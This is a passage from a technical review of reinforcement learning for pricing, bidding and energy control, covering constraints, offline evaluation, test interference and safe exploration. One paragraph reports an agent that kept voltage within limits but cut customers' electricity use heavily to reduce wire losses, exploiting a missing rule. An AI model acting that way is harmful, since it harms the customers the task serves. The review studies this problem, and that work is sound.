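| Every generator on | £4.34 million | 3.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

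The multipliers eliminated reserve shortages and greatly reduced overloads, but more than doubled the cost. Some overloads remained, although the target was zero. When the lines lost capacity, the agent's overload rate rose from 5.9 to 15.6 percent while its daily cost stayed at £3.50 million, so it apparently kept running the generators much as before.

In another test, twelve agents controlled batteries, solar equipment and flexible electricity use on a local network. Voltage had to stay within 6 percent of its normal level, and it almost always did, even when the agents did nothing. When the researchers narrowed the range to 4 percent, agents trained with a fixed penalty broke the limit in 10.2 percent of half-hours, compared with 16.5 percent for agents trained with multipliers and 18.2 percent with no control. A multiplier is adjusted in response to violations, and there were probably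 too few to adjust it well. Pan and colleagues explain a similar result in a related test this way.

For the same reason, a violation rate of zero may mean only that the test was easy. Under normal conditions in the simulated data center, no policy ran short of power or overheated the servers, not even one that did no scheduling.

*Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch* (2026) found that agents controlling batteries usually performed only modestly worse after the network's layout changed. The more consistent agents received the new layout as part of their state. An agent is more likely to respect a new limit if its state includes the change, but it also needs training on enough different limits to learn how to respond.

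*PRO-Bid* (2026) tested a new advertising bidding agent live for seven days on a large e-commerce platform, and compliance with advertisers' limits improved by 6.18 percent over the reinforcement learning system already in use. *HALO* (2025) reports that, in tests, its agent met return-on-investment limits more than 90 percent of the time in one bidding mode. The agent lowered its bids early in the period, while other methods reacted too late to recover. A compliance rate just above 90 percent would still leave almost one campaign in ten below the return its advertiser asked for.

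### Rules that are hard to write as a cost

All these methods assume that someone can state the limit. In the cooling project, managers could easily say whether a particular situation broke a rule, but they could not list every rule in advance. Some of the rules they wrote conflicted, which left the agent with no permitted action. Others were so strict that they ruled out actions the existing controls took routinely. The engineers found these errors by comparing the agent's decisions with those of the existing controls, then revised the limits with Trane.

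A missing rule can be harder to notice than a conflicting one. In another test by Pan and colleagues, agents could reduce or delay customers' electricity use. Their reward was based only on the energy lost in the wires, and their safety measure covered only voltage. The best-scoring agent almost never broke the voltage limit, but it cut customers' use by about 17 megawatt-hours a day to reduce losses by roughly one megawatt-hour, a trade few customers would accept.

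Fairness rules are difficult because they compare people, and an average can hide the differences. Suppose a ride-hailing firm limits the average wait to six minutes. It meets the limit even if 90 percent of passengers wait five minutes and the other 10 percent, all in one district, wait 15 minutes. A separate limit for each district would fix this case, but not unequal treatment of a group the firm did not think to measure.

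Legal rules may also depend on facts that the agent's data do not contain, such as whether a trader intended to cancel an order or whether two sellers had an agreement. Even when the firm can measure a violation, a penalty deters the agent only if it exceeds the expected gain. An agent that expects to gain $10,000 from an illegal action and pay a $6,000 penalty will take the action. A multiplier that enforces an average limit can also permit occasional violations, and a court is unlikely to excuse them just because the firm complied on most days.

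Where possible, designers should turn a legal rule into a limit on actions. For example, an agent that sets one price for everyone can't show different prices to different customers at the same time. For harms that depend on later outcomes, Rawat says that testing agents against safety limits defined by the people affected is an open problem. Until firms can run such tests reliably, they need people who can stop the agent for reasons that its reward and constraints don't cover.

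## Judging a policy from past records

A firm usually loses less money by rejecting a bad policy before it goes live than by stopping it afterwards. If it has priced its products for years, it can use its records of prices and sales to train a new policy (offline learning) and to estimate how well that policy would have done (off-policy evaluation). *AIGP* (2026), for example, describes a pricing system for online retail that learns long-term values from recorded price histories, because a price change can affect a product's exposure in search results, and so its sales, for several days.

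A new policy is hard to judge from past records because they describe what happened under the old one. They contain little information about prices the old policy rarely or never set, or about situations that only a different policy would have created.

### Prices nobody charged

Suppose a shop has only charged $8, $9 or $10 for a lamp, and sold 52, 51 and 50 a week at those prices. A straight line fits the data perfectly and predicts 40 sales a week at $20, which would bring in $800 instead of the $500 earned at $10. But a competitor sells the same lamp for $12, so the shop would sell almost none at $20. This is an example of *extrapolation error*, where a model's estimate for an action outside the records is wrong and nothing in the records corrects it.

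An agent makes the problem worse because it searches for the highest estimate, which is often the one with the largest upward error. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) measured this on several datasets. The recorded actions averaged about 60 to 80 percent of the largest possible size, but a policy that maximized the learned values almost always chose actions at the edge of the permitted range. Such an agent would set the shop's price at $20 if that were the highest price the software allowed.

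The error also spreads to other estimates. The Q-learning update for one day uses the highest estimated value for the next, so an inflated estimate for Tuesday raises the estimate for Monday. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that these errors accumulate and can drive the policy toward untried actions. An agent learning in the shop would charge $20, sell nothing and correct its estimate, but an offline agent can't test the price.

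### Pessimistic training and what it misses

The usual remedy is to lower the estimates for actions with little data behind them:

cautious estimate = ordinary estimate − penalty for thin data

In one standard version, the penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the action appears in the records for that situation. A price with four records gets ten times the penalty of one with 400.

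*Conservative Q-learning*, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, has a similar effect without counting records. It trains the agent to minimize

prediction error + α × (soft maximum of the estimates for all actions − average estimate for the recorded actions)

The soft maximum is a smooth version of the highest estimate. To reduce the part in brackets, the agent has to lower its high estimates for untried actions while keeping up its estimates for recorded ones. As a result, it no longer favors the $20 lamp. The setting α determines how much weight this penalty gets relative to fitting the data. Meta also trains its bidding agent conservatively to avoid overestimating untried actions.

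Rawat tested these methods on a simulated retailer with 30 perishable units to sell over 20 periods. The agents learned from records of 500 past seasons in which a sensible rule, with some random variation, had set the prices. Without protection against extrapolation error, offline learning earned 24.7 percent of the best possible return. Conservative Q-learning earned 92.6 percent, but an agent that imitated the old prices earned 96.8 percent.

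Imitation did well because the old rule was already close to the best one. It would help a firm with a poor rule much less. When the cost of each unsold unit rose from $2 to $10, every method, including the pessimistic ones, earned only about half of the best possible return.

The right degree of caution, set by α, is hard to find. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives 1 to 10 as a common range, but Rawat had to lower α to 0.1 because higher values made the agent repeat the old policy's usual choice in most situations. A researcher with a simulator can check which setting earns more, but a firm with only records has to rely on the estimates described below.

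Pessimism does the most harm when the records omit the best action. In another of Rawat's examples, a firm decides when to replace an engine, and its records contain no case of replacing one with high mileage. Replacing a high-mileage engine is the right choice, with a true value of 4.31. Ordinary offline learning estimated that value at zero and conservative Q-learning estimated it at −2.78, so the added caution made the estimate worse.

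*Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (Shimizu, Levine and colleagues, 2024) reduces this drawback by separating untried actions that are easy to estimate from those that are hard. The agent needs little extra caution about a lamp price of $9.50, which lies between two recorded prices, but more about $20, which is far outside them. The method can make better use of the gaps in the records, but it still can't show whether customers would pay $11.90.

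### Three estimates of the same policy

Before choosing a policy, the firm also needs to estimate what each candidate would earn. A *fitted value model* does this by learning values that satisfy

value of today's choice = today's profit + δ × value of the new policy's choice tomorrow

where δ is the discount factor. The estimate for the policy is its average value over the recorded starting situations. This uses all the data, but it fails if the new policy leads to situations the model has rarely encountered.

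*Importance weighting* uses recorded profits instead of predicted ones. It gives more weight to histories that the new policy would have been more likely to produce:

weight of one decision = probability under the new policy / probability under the old policy

estimated profit = average of (product of all the weights × total profit)

Suppose the old policy chose between two actions by tossing a coin, and the new policy always takes one of them. Each decision that matches the new policy has a weight of 1 / 0.5 = 2, and each mismatch has a weight of zero. A history of four matching decisions therefore has a weight of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16.

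Rawat writes out these weights for twelve histories of the engine problem. Only one history matched the new policy at all four decisions. Its return was 2.224, so the estimate was 16 × 2.224 / 12 = 2.97, compared with a true value of 2.05. Without that history, the estimate would have been zero. Weighting each period's profit only by the decisions made up to then brought the estimate to 1.84. But this method also soon fails as histories get longer, because only about one history in 1,024 would match the new policy at all ten decisions, and about one in a trillion at all 40.

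The *doubly robust* method starts with the model's prediction and uses weighted records to correct it. For a single decision, the estimate is the average of

predicted profit under the new policy + weight × (actual profit − predicted profit for the recorded choice)

Suppose the model predicts $300 a day at a low price, but the shop earned $280 a day on the half of days when it charged that price. Those days have a weight of 2 and the others zero, so the average correction is 0.5 × 2 × (−$20) = −$20, which lowers the estimate to $280. For longer histories, the method applies a similar correction at every step.

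This estimate is right on average if either the value model or the recorded probabilities are correct, but any single estimate can still be badly wrong. In a simulation with 16 decisions per history, Rawat found a typical error of 0.76 when both were correct and 6.4 when only the value model was. Many firms never record the probability of each action and have to estimate it, which makes errors of this kind likely.

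### Random discounts that missed the best policy

Rawat tested all three methods in the simulated discount market described earlier, where customers compare each offer with the average discount so far. Charging full price was the best of the six candidate policies. The others were discounts of 5 and 10 percent, random discounts, a short-sighted rule that maximized the margin on each sale, and an agent trained by conservative Q-learning.

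Each method ranked the candidates using 500 recorded histories. One set of records came from discounts chosen at random for each customer, another from the short-sighted rule with some random variation, and a third from seven past policies, also with some variation. The table shows how well each ranking matched the true one over ten repetitions, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

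| Records | Fitted value model | Doubly robust | Importance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random discounts | −0.04 | 0.05 | −0.30 |
| Short-sighted rule | −0.33 | −0.17 | −0.65 |
| Seven past policies | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

With random discounts, the fitted model on average valued full price at 3.72 and the short-sighted rule at 3.80, while their true values were 3.95 and 3.61. The policy it picked fell short of the best one by 0.21 on average, about as much as a candidate picked at random would. With records from seven policies, the shortfall was 0.04.

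Random discounts can be poor data for judging a policy of nearly always charging full price, even though every customer could have received any of the six offers. The average of many random offers hardly varies. If the six levels are evenly spaced from zero to 25 percent, the average after 40 customers is usually between 10 and 15 percent. A firm that nearly always charges full price has a much lower average discount, and random offers almost never produce a long enough run of full prices to match it. In the study, 75 percent of the situations that the full-price policy encountered had a lower average discount than 99 percent of those in the random records. The records therefore showed how customers responded to full price only when those customers had come to expect discounts.

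Each of the seven past policies had followed its own pattern long enough to move the average to a different level. Together, they covered the situations that arise from charging full price.

Importance weighting failed for a different reason. Its *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted histories that would be as informative, was about 1.5 out of 500 for the full-price policy under random discounts. It rose to 69 with the mixed records, but full price was an easier case because it was one of the seven past policies. For the conservatively trained agent, which was new, the effective sample size was still only 1.5. The fitted model valued that agent almost exactly, so varied situations helped the model even with an unfamiliar policy.

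This gives a firm a reason to keep records from old pricing policies, and to try a new policy for weeks at a time as well as varying individual prices.

### Causes missing from the records

Even plentiful records can mislead if people chose the prices for reasons nobody wrote down. Suppose a garden shop normally sells 100 chairs a week at $10. One week, the manager expects rain to reduce sales to 60, so the shop cuts the price to $8 and sells 75. The price cut added 15 sales, but the records show 100 sales at $10 and 75 at $8. An agent that doesn't know about the forecast would conclude that discounts reduce sales.

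Statisticians call the forecast an *unmeasured confounder*, because it affects both the action and the result but is missing from the records. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains that, with such a confounder, the recorded link between actions and rewards no longer shows the effect of an action. Adding more records does not remove this bias. Importance weights don't remove it either, because the true probability of a price cut depended on the forecast.

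Rawat simulated a store in which promotions were more likely when customers were already inclined to buy. The standard estimate made promotions look more effective than they were, and the error grew over successive steps. Adjusting for recorded market conditions removed the error, but only because the simulation included a suitable record. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) points out that nobody can verify from offline data alone that every factor affecting both decisions and outcomes has been recorded.

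A large grocery experiment suggests that estimates of price effects from past sales records can be badly wrong. Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024), in *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, studied 389,890 random prices for 409 products in 82 stores. In the experiment, a 10 percent price increase reduced sales by about 3.4 percent. Ordinary price changes at 34 other stores implied a drop of about 20 percent. The standard statistical corrections, including controlling for promotions and using wholesale prices, did not close the gap.

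Hidden causes may not explain the whole gap. In The Unjournal's 2026 set of reviews, *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Does Not Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, Lars Roemheld doubts the experimental figure because it implies that a 20 percent price increase would raise revenue by about 12 percent and multiply a typical grocer's thin profits. Roemheld also notes that 93 percent of the ordinary price changes were temporary promotions, which shoppers may notice more than an unannounced change. A second reviewer argues that the demand formula may be too rigid to compare different price levels. Whichever explanation is right, a pricing agent trained on the ordinary records could misjudge the effect of a lasting price change.

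Recent methods are designed to measure how much a hidden cause could affect the estimate of a policy's value. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes *sensitivity analysis*, in which the analyst sets a limit on the influence of hidden causes and calculates the range of values a policy could have. If the range is wide, the firm needs more data before it can trust the estimate. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) uses such limits to choose policies, including one meant to improve on an existing baseline.

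These ranges are most useful when a hidden cause affects a single decision. Rawat reports that if it can affect every decision, the range grows exponentially with the number of decisions. In medical applications, the results became uninformative once a hidden cause could change the odds of each treatment by a factor of about 1.5. A manager who sets prices every week using private knowledge of demand creates the same problem.

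### Live tests when customers share stock or drivers

A firm therefore still needs live evidence before a full rollout. Randomizing prices shows how customers respond when no manager has chosen the price for an unrecorded reason. Testing the complete policy shows which situations it creates. Firms usually do both with an *A/B test*, which randomly assigns some customers or products to the new policy and the rest to the old one.

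This comparison is misleading when the two groups affect each other, which researchers call *interference*. Suppose 200 passengers request rides and only 120 drivers are free. When the old dispatcher handles everyone, each half of the passengers gets 60 drivers. In the test, a new dispatcher handles one half, reacts faster and gets 80 drivers, leaving 40 for the other half. The new dispatcher completes twice as many trips as the old one in the test, but using it for everyone would still produce 120 trips in total.

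Interference can reverse the result of a price test. Suppose a firm sells two groups of products that cost nothing to make, and each product's sales are 10 − 2 × its own price + the other group's price. At $4, every product earns $24. The firm then tests a higher price by raising one group to $4.20. Products in that group earn $23.52 each, while the others gain customers and earn $24.80 each. Comparing the two groups suggests that the increase loses $1.28 per product, but raising every price to $4.20 would increase earnings from $24 to $24.36 per product.

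In *Price Experimentation and Interference*, Johari, Page and Weintraub (2023) prove that this reversal can happen and propose a correction for tests that split products equally. The firm measures how much the unchanged products' profit rose during the test and adds twice that amount to the estimate. Here the rise is $0.80, so the corrected effect is −$1.28 + $1.60 = $0.32, close to the true $0.36. The correction fails if demand changes for other reasons during the test.

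Johari and colleagues applied their model to published estimates for Airbnb, the home-rental platform, and found that every market they examined was vulnerable to a reversal. The estimates did not include how readily guests switch between listings, so the result shows that reversals are plausible but not how common they are.

*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020) measured a smaller version of the problem at Airbnb. One part of the test changed booking fees for individual listings, and another changed them for whole clusters of similar listings. The first design, which is the usual one, overstated the loss of bookings, and interference accounted for 32.6 percent of its estimate. Clustering reduced the bias but left fewer independent units to compare, so clustered tests need more data to detect the same effect.

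*One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* (2026) finds that when stock is limited, randomizing the scarcer side of the market can remove the main part of the bias, while randomizing the more plentiful side can leave it in place. If guests are scarcer than rooms, the firm should randomize guests, but in a pricing experiment that would mean charging two people different amounts for the same room.

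*The Double Diagonal Estimator* (2026) randomly assigns both customers and listings to the new or old policy, then uses the mixed pairs, such as a new-policy customer with an old-policy listing, to correct the comparison between the policies. For small effects, it underestimates the true effect and an earlier two-sided method overestimates it, so the two estimates together could give a useful range.

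*The Price of Isolation* (2026) cites tests in which shared budgets produced a bias of up to 230 percent of the effect. Complete separation, which gives each group its own customers and items, prevents this competition between the groups, but customers then choose from a smaller selection and engage less.

Ride-hailing firms can avoid splitting drivers between policies by switching a whole city from one policy to another every few hours, as DiDi did. The discount market would need longer periods. If the firm charged half its customers full price and gave the other half discounts, both groups would compare their offers with the same average, and the benefit of full price would never appear. A fair test would keep separate markets on separate policies until customers' expectations had time to change.

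## Safe exploration in a live business

A live test shows how much a new policy earns, but the firm pays for the policy's mistakes during the test. *Safe exploration* means learning from live trials while keeping losses or constraint violations within a set limit, both during learning and afterward. An agent that eventually finds excellent prices still fails this standard if it loses a third of the firm's revenue while learning.

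Simulators can't always replace live exploration, because they may not pick the best policy. Mou, Huo and colleagues (2022), in *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding*, compared ten of Alibaba's bidding policies in a simulator and in live tests. The policy that ranked first in the simulator came ninth live, and the live winner had ranked seventh in the simulator. The simulator left out the first stage of the auction and kept market prices the same whatever the agent bid.

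### What a guarantee can promise

Suppose a firm wants a test to cost at most 5 percent of its revenue. If that limit is guaranteed only *on average*, small losses in some tests can offset large ones in others. If it is guaranteed *with high probability*, one test in 20 might still exceed it, by any amount. To guarantee that the limit *always* holds, the firm must know the worst case, which firms rarely do for revenue.

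Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that even the best policy can earn less than the existing one through bad luck. An allowance for luck would have to grow with the square root of the test's length. If daily revenue typically varies by $1,000, luck typically shifts the total by about $2,000 over four days and $10,000 over a hundred. Many guarantees therefore cover expected revenue, so actual revenue can still fall below the limit.

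*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) addresses a limit that must hold with certainty, for uses such as investment and health care. Its analysis assumes that the incumbent earns a known, constant reward.

### Saving up for a trial

The simplest rule comes from Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*. At every point in the test, the firm must satisfy

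total revenue so far ≥ (1 − α) × what the incumbent would have earned so far

where α is the share of revenue the firm is willing to lose. Suppose the incumbent earns exactly $100 a day and α is 5 percent. On each day that the firm keeps the incumbent, it earns $5 more than the rule requires, and this surplus builds up as a budget for trials. A trial that might earn nothing needs a budget of $95. The firm has saved that much after 19 days, so day 20 is the first day whose whole revenue it can risk. If the trial fails completely, the firm has earned $1,900 in 20 days, which is exactly 95 percent of $2,000.

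After a complete failure, the firm has to wait until day 40 to take the same risk again. If the trial earns $80 instead, the wait ends on day 24. The firm can also start much earlier if it can rule out a complete failure:

| Least the trial day can earn | Budget needed | First possible trial |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $95 | Day 20 |
| $60 | $35 | Day 8 |
| $80 | $15 | Day 4 |
| $90 | $5 | Day 2 |

The firm doesn't know these minimums in practice, so the method of Wu and colleagues uses past trials to estimate the lowest plausible average revenue of each option. Each day an ordinary bandit method proposes an option. The firm tries it if the budget would cover the loss at that lowest estimate, and otherwise uses the incumbent. The estimates become more precise as results come in, so trying a good option requires less budget. A cruder method builds up enough budget at the start to cover every loss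 that learning could cause. This multiplies the worst-case loss from learning, whereas alternating between building up budget and trying options only adds to it.

The standard guarantee assumes that each option's average revenue stays the same and that a trial has no effect on later days. Wu and colleagues also give a method for rewards that change arbitrarily, but in that case the safety limit adds more to the revenue lost while learning.

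*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the rule to decisions that depend on features of the situation, such as who the customer is. It assumes expected revenue is a linear function of those features. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) relaxes the rule by checking it only on set dates. If the only check falls on day 20, the firm can risk all of day 1's revenue, as long as it makes up any loss by then. This suits only firms with enough cash in reserve to pay their staff without relying on each week's revenue.

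### When a trial affects later days

Suppose a shop that usually earns $100 a day tries a deep discount and earns $120. Its customers stock up, and the next four days at the normal price bring in only $85 each. The shop has earned $460 in five days, less than the $475 it needs to keep losses within 5 percent of its usual $500. A bandit method would record the trial as a $20 gain. Returning to the normal price doesn't rebuild the budget for exploration, because customers already have what they need.

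Garcelon and colleagues handle this by having the agent keep a set of models that fit the records so far. It finds the policy that looks best under the most favorable of these models, then calculates the least that policy could plausibly earn, including the effect of the situations it leads to. It runs the policy only if the budget covers that outcome. The guarantee holds with high probability, but it assumes that any policy can eventually get from any situation to any other, so it doesn't apply where damage can be permanent, such as when a customer never comes back. The tests used only artificial problems.

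*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that checks whether an updated policy would do well enough compared with the incumbent. It does this by applying importance weighting to its own past decisions, without modeling the environment. The check is most useful when each update is small.

A cumulative budget also allows a disastrous week after a long run of good ones. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) instead limits the expected loss in every episode, or separate run of the task. If each day is an episode in the $100 example, no trial may have an expected revenue below $95, however much unused budget the firm has built up. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) also applies its limit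 to each episode, but its method has to start from a policy known to satisfy the limit by some margin. A firm may have such a policy for a warehouse with years of records, but probably not for a newly launched product.

### Trials close to the incumbent

Mou and colleagues worked out how far Alibaba's trial bids could safely move from the incumbent's. Leaving out discounting, the limit is

largest change in a bid = acceptable loss / (most that a one-unit change can cost × number of trial bids)

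Suppose a campaign brings in $1,000 and the firm is willing to lose $50. If changing one bid by a cent can cost at most $2.50, and the agent experiments with ten bids, it can move each bid by up to 2 cents. Within that range, the agent favors bids it currently estimates to be good, so the trials are more informative than purely random ones.

The calculation assumes that results change smoothly with the bid and that the firm knows how steeply they change. This is plausible for a campaign that enters thousands of auctions, but much less so for a shop that moves its price from one cent below that of an identical product to one cent above it.

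In a live test with 1,300 advertisers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, this kind of exploration reduced the value that advertisers won by 1.83 percent, compared with 3.32 percent for plain random noise. Both averages are within the team's 5 percent limit, but some advertisers may have lost more.

Exploring brought a modest benefit. A policy trained only on the incumbent's records won 3.20 percent more value than Alibaba's standard method. After three rounds of live exploration and retraining, the advantage was 3.75 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from better use of existing records. The extra 0.55 percentage points are uncertain because the study reports no margins of error.

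### Meta's bidding agent

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies*, Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues (2023) started from the rule Meta already used to bid on behalf of advertisers, a formula with a couple of dozen adjustable numbers. To get varied data, they multiplied each bid by a random factor with a standard deviation of 5 percent, so about two-thirds of bids moved by less than 5 percent. The software also capped the change at 50 percent, but that is ten standard deviations, so the cap would almost never have applied, and the protection came mainly from the small size of the random changes.

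Even this noise lowered performance by about 0.5 percent. The team considered that loss close to the most it could accept, even for two weeks on a fraction of traffic. At Meta's scale, a slightly worse policy can cost millions of dollars within hours.

The records covered about 200,000 week-long campaigns and 1.2 billion bidding decisions, one per campaign per minute. The team trained the agent offline with a version of conservative Q-learning. Meta used neural networks only during training and deployed the old formula with new numbers, so engineers could still inspect the result and the system needed no new infrastructure.

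Two live tests, each lasting a week and covering about 50 billion ad impressions, compared the new numbers with the old ones. The first found a gain of 0.17 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.3 percent. The second, run after launch with the old numbers in the test group, found a gain of 0.16 percent (0.03 to 0.27).

The noise lowered performance by three times as much as the agent raised it, but only temporarily and in few campaigns. Meta does not give the exact share of traffic. If the noise ran on 5 percent of traffic for two weeks, the total loss equaled 0.35 percent of one day's performance, and the new policy would recover that in just over two days. With noise on all traffic, recovery would take about six weeks, so a firm that had to collect new records every month would lose more from exploring than it gained.

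This makes cautious exploration a good investment for a very large platform but a doubtful one for a small firm. With a hundredth of the traffic, the margin of error would be about ten times as wide, roughly 1.2 percentage points either way, which is too wide to detect a gain of 0.17 percent.

The safeguards also limited the gain. Korenkevych and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could find only policies the old formula could express and could reliably improve on the old policy only by staying close to it. In their simulator, the same method gained more than 0.5 percent.

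Pinterest's system explores continuously in a similarly narrow range. *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (Zhou, Loh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tunes the existing controller, which still adjusts bids within seconds. Once a day, the agent raises or lowers each of two controller settings by a fixed percentage or leaves it unchanged, so it has only nine options. Part of each campaign's budget pays for trying these options at random on a separate group of users. Bad trials therefore can't use up the main budget, though every advertiser pays for some exploration.

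In a seven-day test, the cost per click fell by 0.25 percent and revenue barely changed. Over the next two months, the cost per click was 0.7 to 1 percent lower than in a small group that kept the old settings. The group was too small for a useful statistical test, so this comparison is only a rough guide. Keeping such a group still lets a business check whether an advantage lasts as the market changes.

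### Uncertainty bounds and a fallback

An agent can take larger steps if it can predict when the incumbent could still prevent a violation. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, let an agent explore only while

cost so far + worst plausible later cost if the fallback takes over after this action < limit

Suppose a building may overheat for at most 60 minutes a month and has already overheated for 35. The agent proposes an action, and its model predicts 15 more minutes of overheating if the old controls take over afterwards. Adding a margin of 8 minutes for the model's uncertainty brings the total to 58, so the agent may act. If the margin were 12 minutes, the total would be 62 and the old controls would take over at once. DeepMind's cooling controller also combined an uncertainty margin with a fallback, but it predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

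The agent practices in its learned model of the building, where it can try dangerous actions without harm. Each practice run ends when the fallback would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of what the fallback would earn. It therefore learns to stay in control when it can safely do better than the fallback.

With high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit throughout learning. This requires a fallback that is safe from the start, a model whose uncertainty range contains the truth, and a known bound on how sharply outcomes change with actions. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses several plausible models and requires the agent to meet the limit in all of them. Both methods worked in simulation and on physical hardware, but neither study tested its method in a business.

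### Staged rollout with automatic reversal

A firm can also limit its losses by controlling how many customers a new policy reaches. In *Balancing Risk and Reward*, Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023) propose a staged rollout in which the firm sets a loss budget and an acceptable chance of exceeding it. After each stage, the software estimates the policy's effect and picks the largest group that keeps the risk acceptable, up to half of all customers. If even the smallest group would be too risky, everyone returns to the old policy.

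Suppose the budget is $10,000 and the first stage has lost $2,000. If the new policy could plausibly lose $4 per customer, the next stage can include roughly 2,000 customers. If better data lower that estimate to $1, the stage can include about 8,000.

In simulations with a 5 percent tolerance, the loss exceeded the budget in about 1.2 percent of runs, even when outcomes did not follow the assumed distribution. The method failed when the new policy's effect kept getting worse, because it uses results from earlier stages to assess each new one. A discount policy could cause this problem if customers gradually learned to wait for lower prices, and switching the policy off would not restore their earlier expectations.

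The method also assumes no interference between customers, so it is unreliable when they share drivers or stock. Li and colleagues tested it on a six-stage release at LinkedIn, but had to simulate individual users from group averages. The test therefore shows that the schedule is plausible but does not establish that it would have protected LinkedIn.

### How much recent work ran live

Few of the 2025 and 2026 studies of pricing and energy let an exploring agent control a real system. *SALE* (2026), a study of pricing when buyers may act strategically, limits each buyer's trial prices to a personal range. It shows mathematically that a narrower range lowers the bound on revenue lost per trial, so the seller can explore for longer.

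*The Value of Information in Resource-Constrained Pricing* (2026) simulated a pricing policy with an added safeguard. In one comparison, the policy earned 3.6 percent more than the incumbent overall. The difference ranged from a gain of 11.3 percent to a loss of 0.7 percent across three types of case, so the policy did not beat the incumbent in every market.

Energy studies also rely heavily on simulation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) includes a simulated building with a battery and a heat pump. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) trained two heating and cooling agents in a simulator and certified one of them afterwards. The certified agent reduced comfort violations by 67 percent relative to a fixed rule, but the headline energy saving of 27.6 percent came from the uncertified agent.

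The exception is *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), in which an agent controlled the heating of an occupied house. It began by imitating the house's previous controller, then improved gradually. A separate layer of software blocked any thermostat setting below 17°C. This guaranteed a minimum setting, but it would not keep the house warm if the heating broke down.

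Nobody appears to have published a live trial of exploration with formal safety guarantees in inventory or trading. Rawat notes that field applications of reinforcement learning are rare and that few are adequately documented, so firms may be running trials that outsiders don't know about. The live advertising systems at Meta and Pinterest relied on small changes and limited traffic. Alibaba's system also had a mathematical bound, but the bound depended on assumptions about the auction.

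### Guarantees in a changing market

Most of these guarantees assume a stable environment and a single learner. Suppose demand drops and the old policy would now earn $80 a day instead of $100. A firm that still uses $100 as its benchmark will blame the trial for the whole decline and may stop a good policy. If demand rises and the old policy would now earn $120, a new policy that earns $100 looks harmless even though it loses a sixth of that revenue. Keeping a control group on the old policy during the trial corrects for such changes, as long as the trial does not affect the control group.

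Competitors' reactions can hide losses from a test that compares two groups of products. Suppose a firm cuts prices on half its products, and a rival responds by cutting prices on everything. Revenue falls by 10 percent in both halves. The comparison shows no difference, so the rollout continues, although the loss is twice the firm's 5 percent limit. Records from before the rival responded are also no longer a reliable guide to the worst case.

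A limit on the firm's losses does not limit harm to its customers either. A trial that raises both prices and profits adds to the budget for further trials. To protect customers, a firm would need a separate limit, such as a cap on price increases.

Safe exploration may help keep prices high, though this is an inference that none of these studies tested. In the simulated market with two sellers, a one-period price cut typically cost the seller about half a period's profit once its rival had responded. Under a 5 percent loss limit, the seller would have to build up its loss allowance for roughly 11 periods before making one such cut. A planned series of cuts could have been profitable, but the limit would make it hard to discover. The concern is weaker when rivals don't respond, because even a small cut then raises profit immediately, so a cautious agent can find it.
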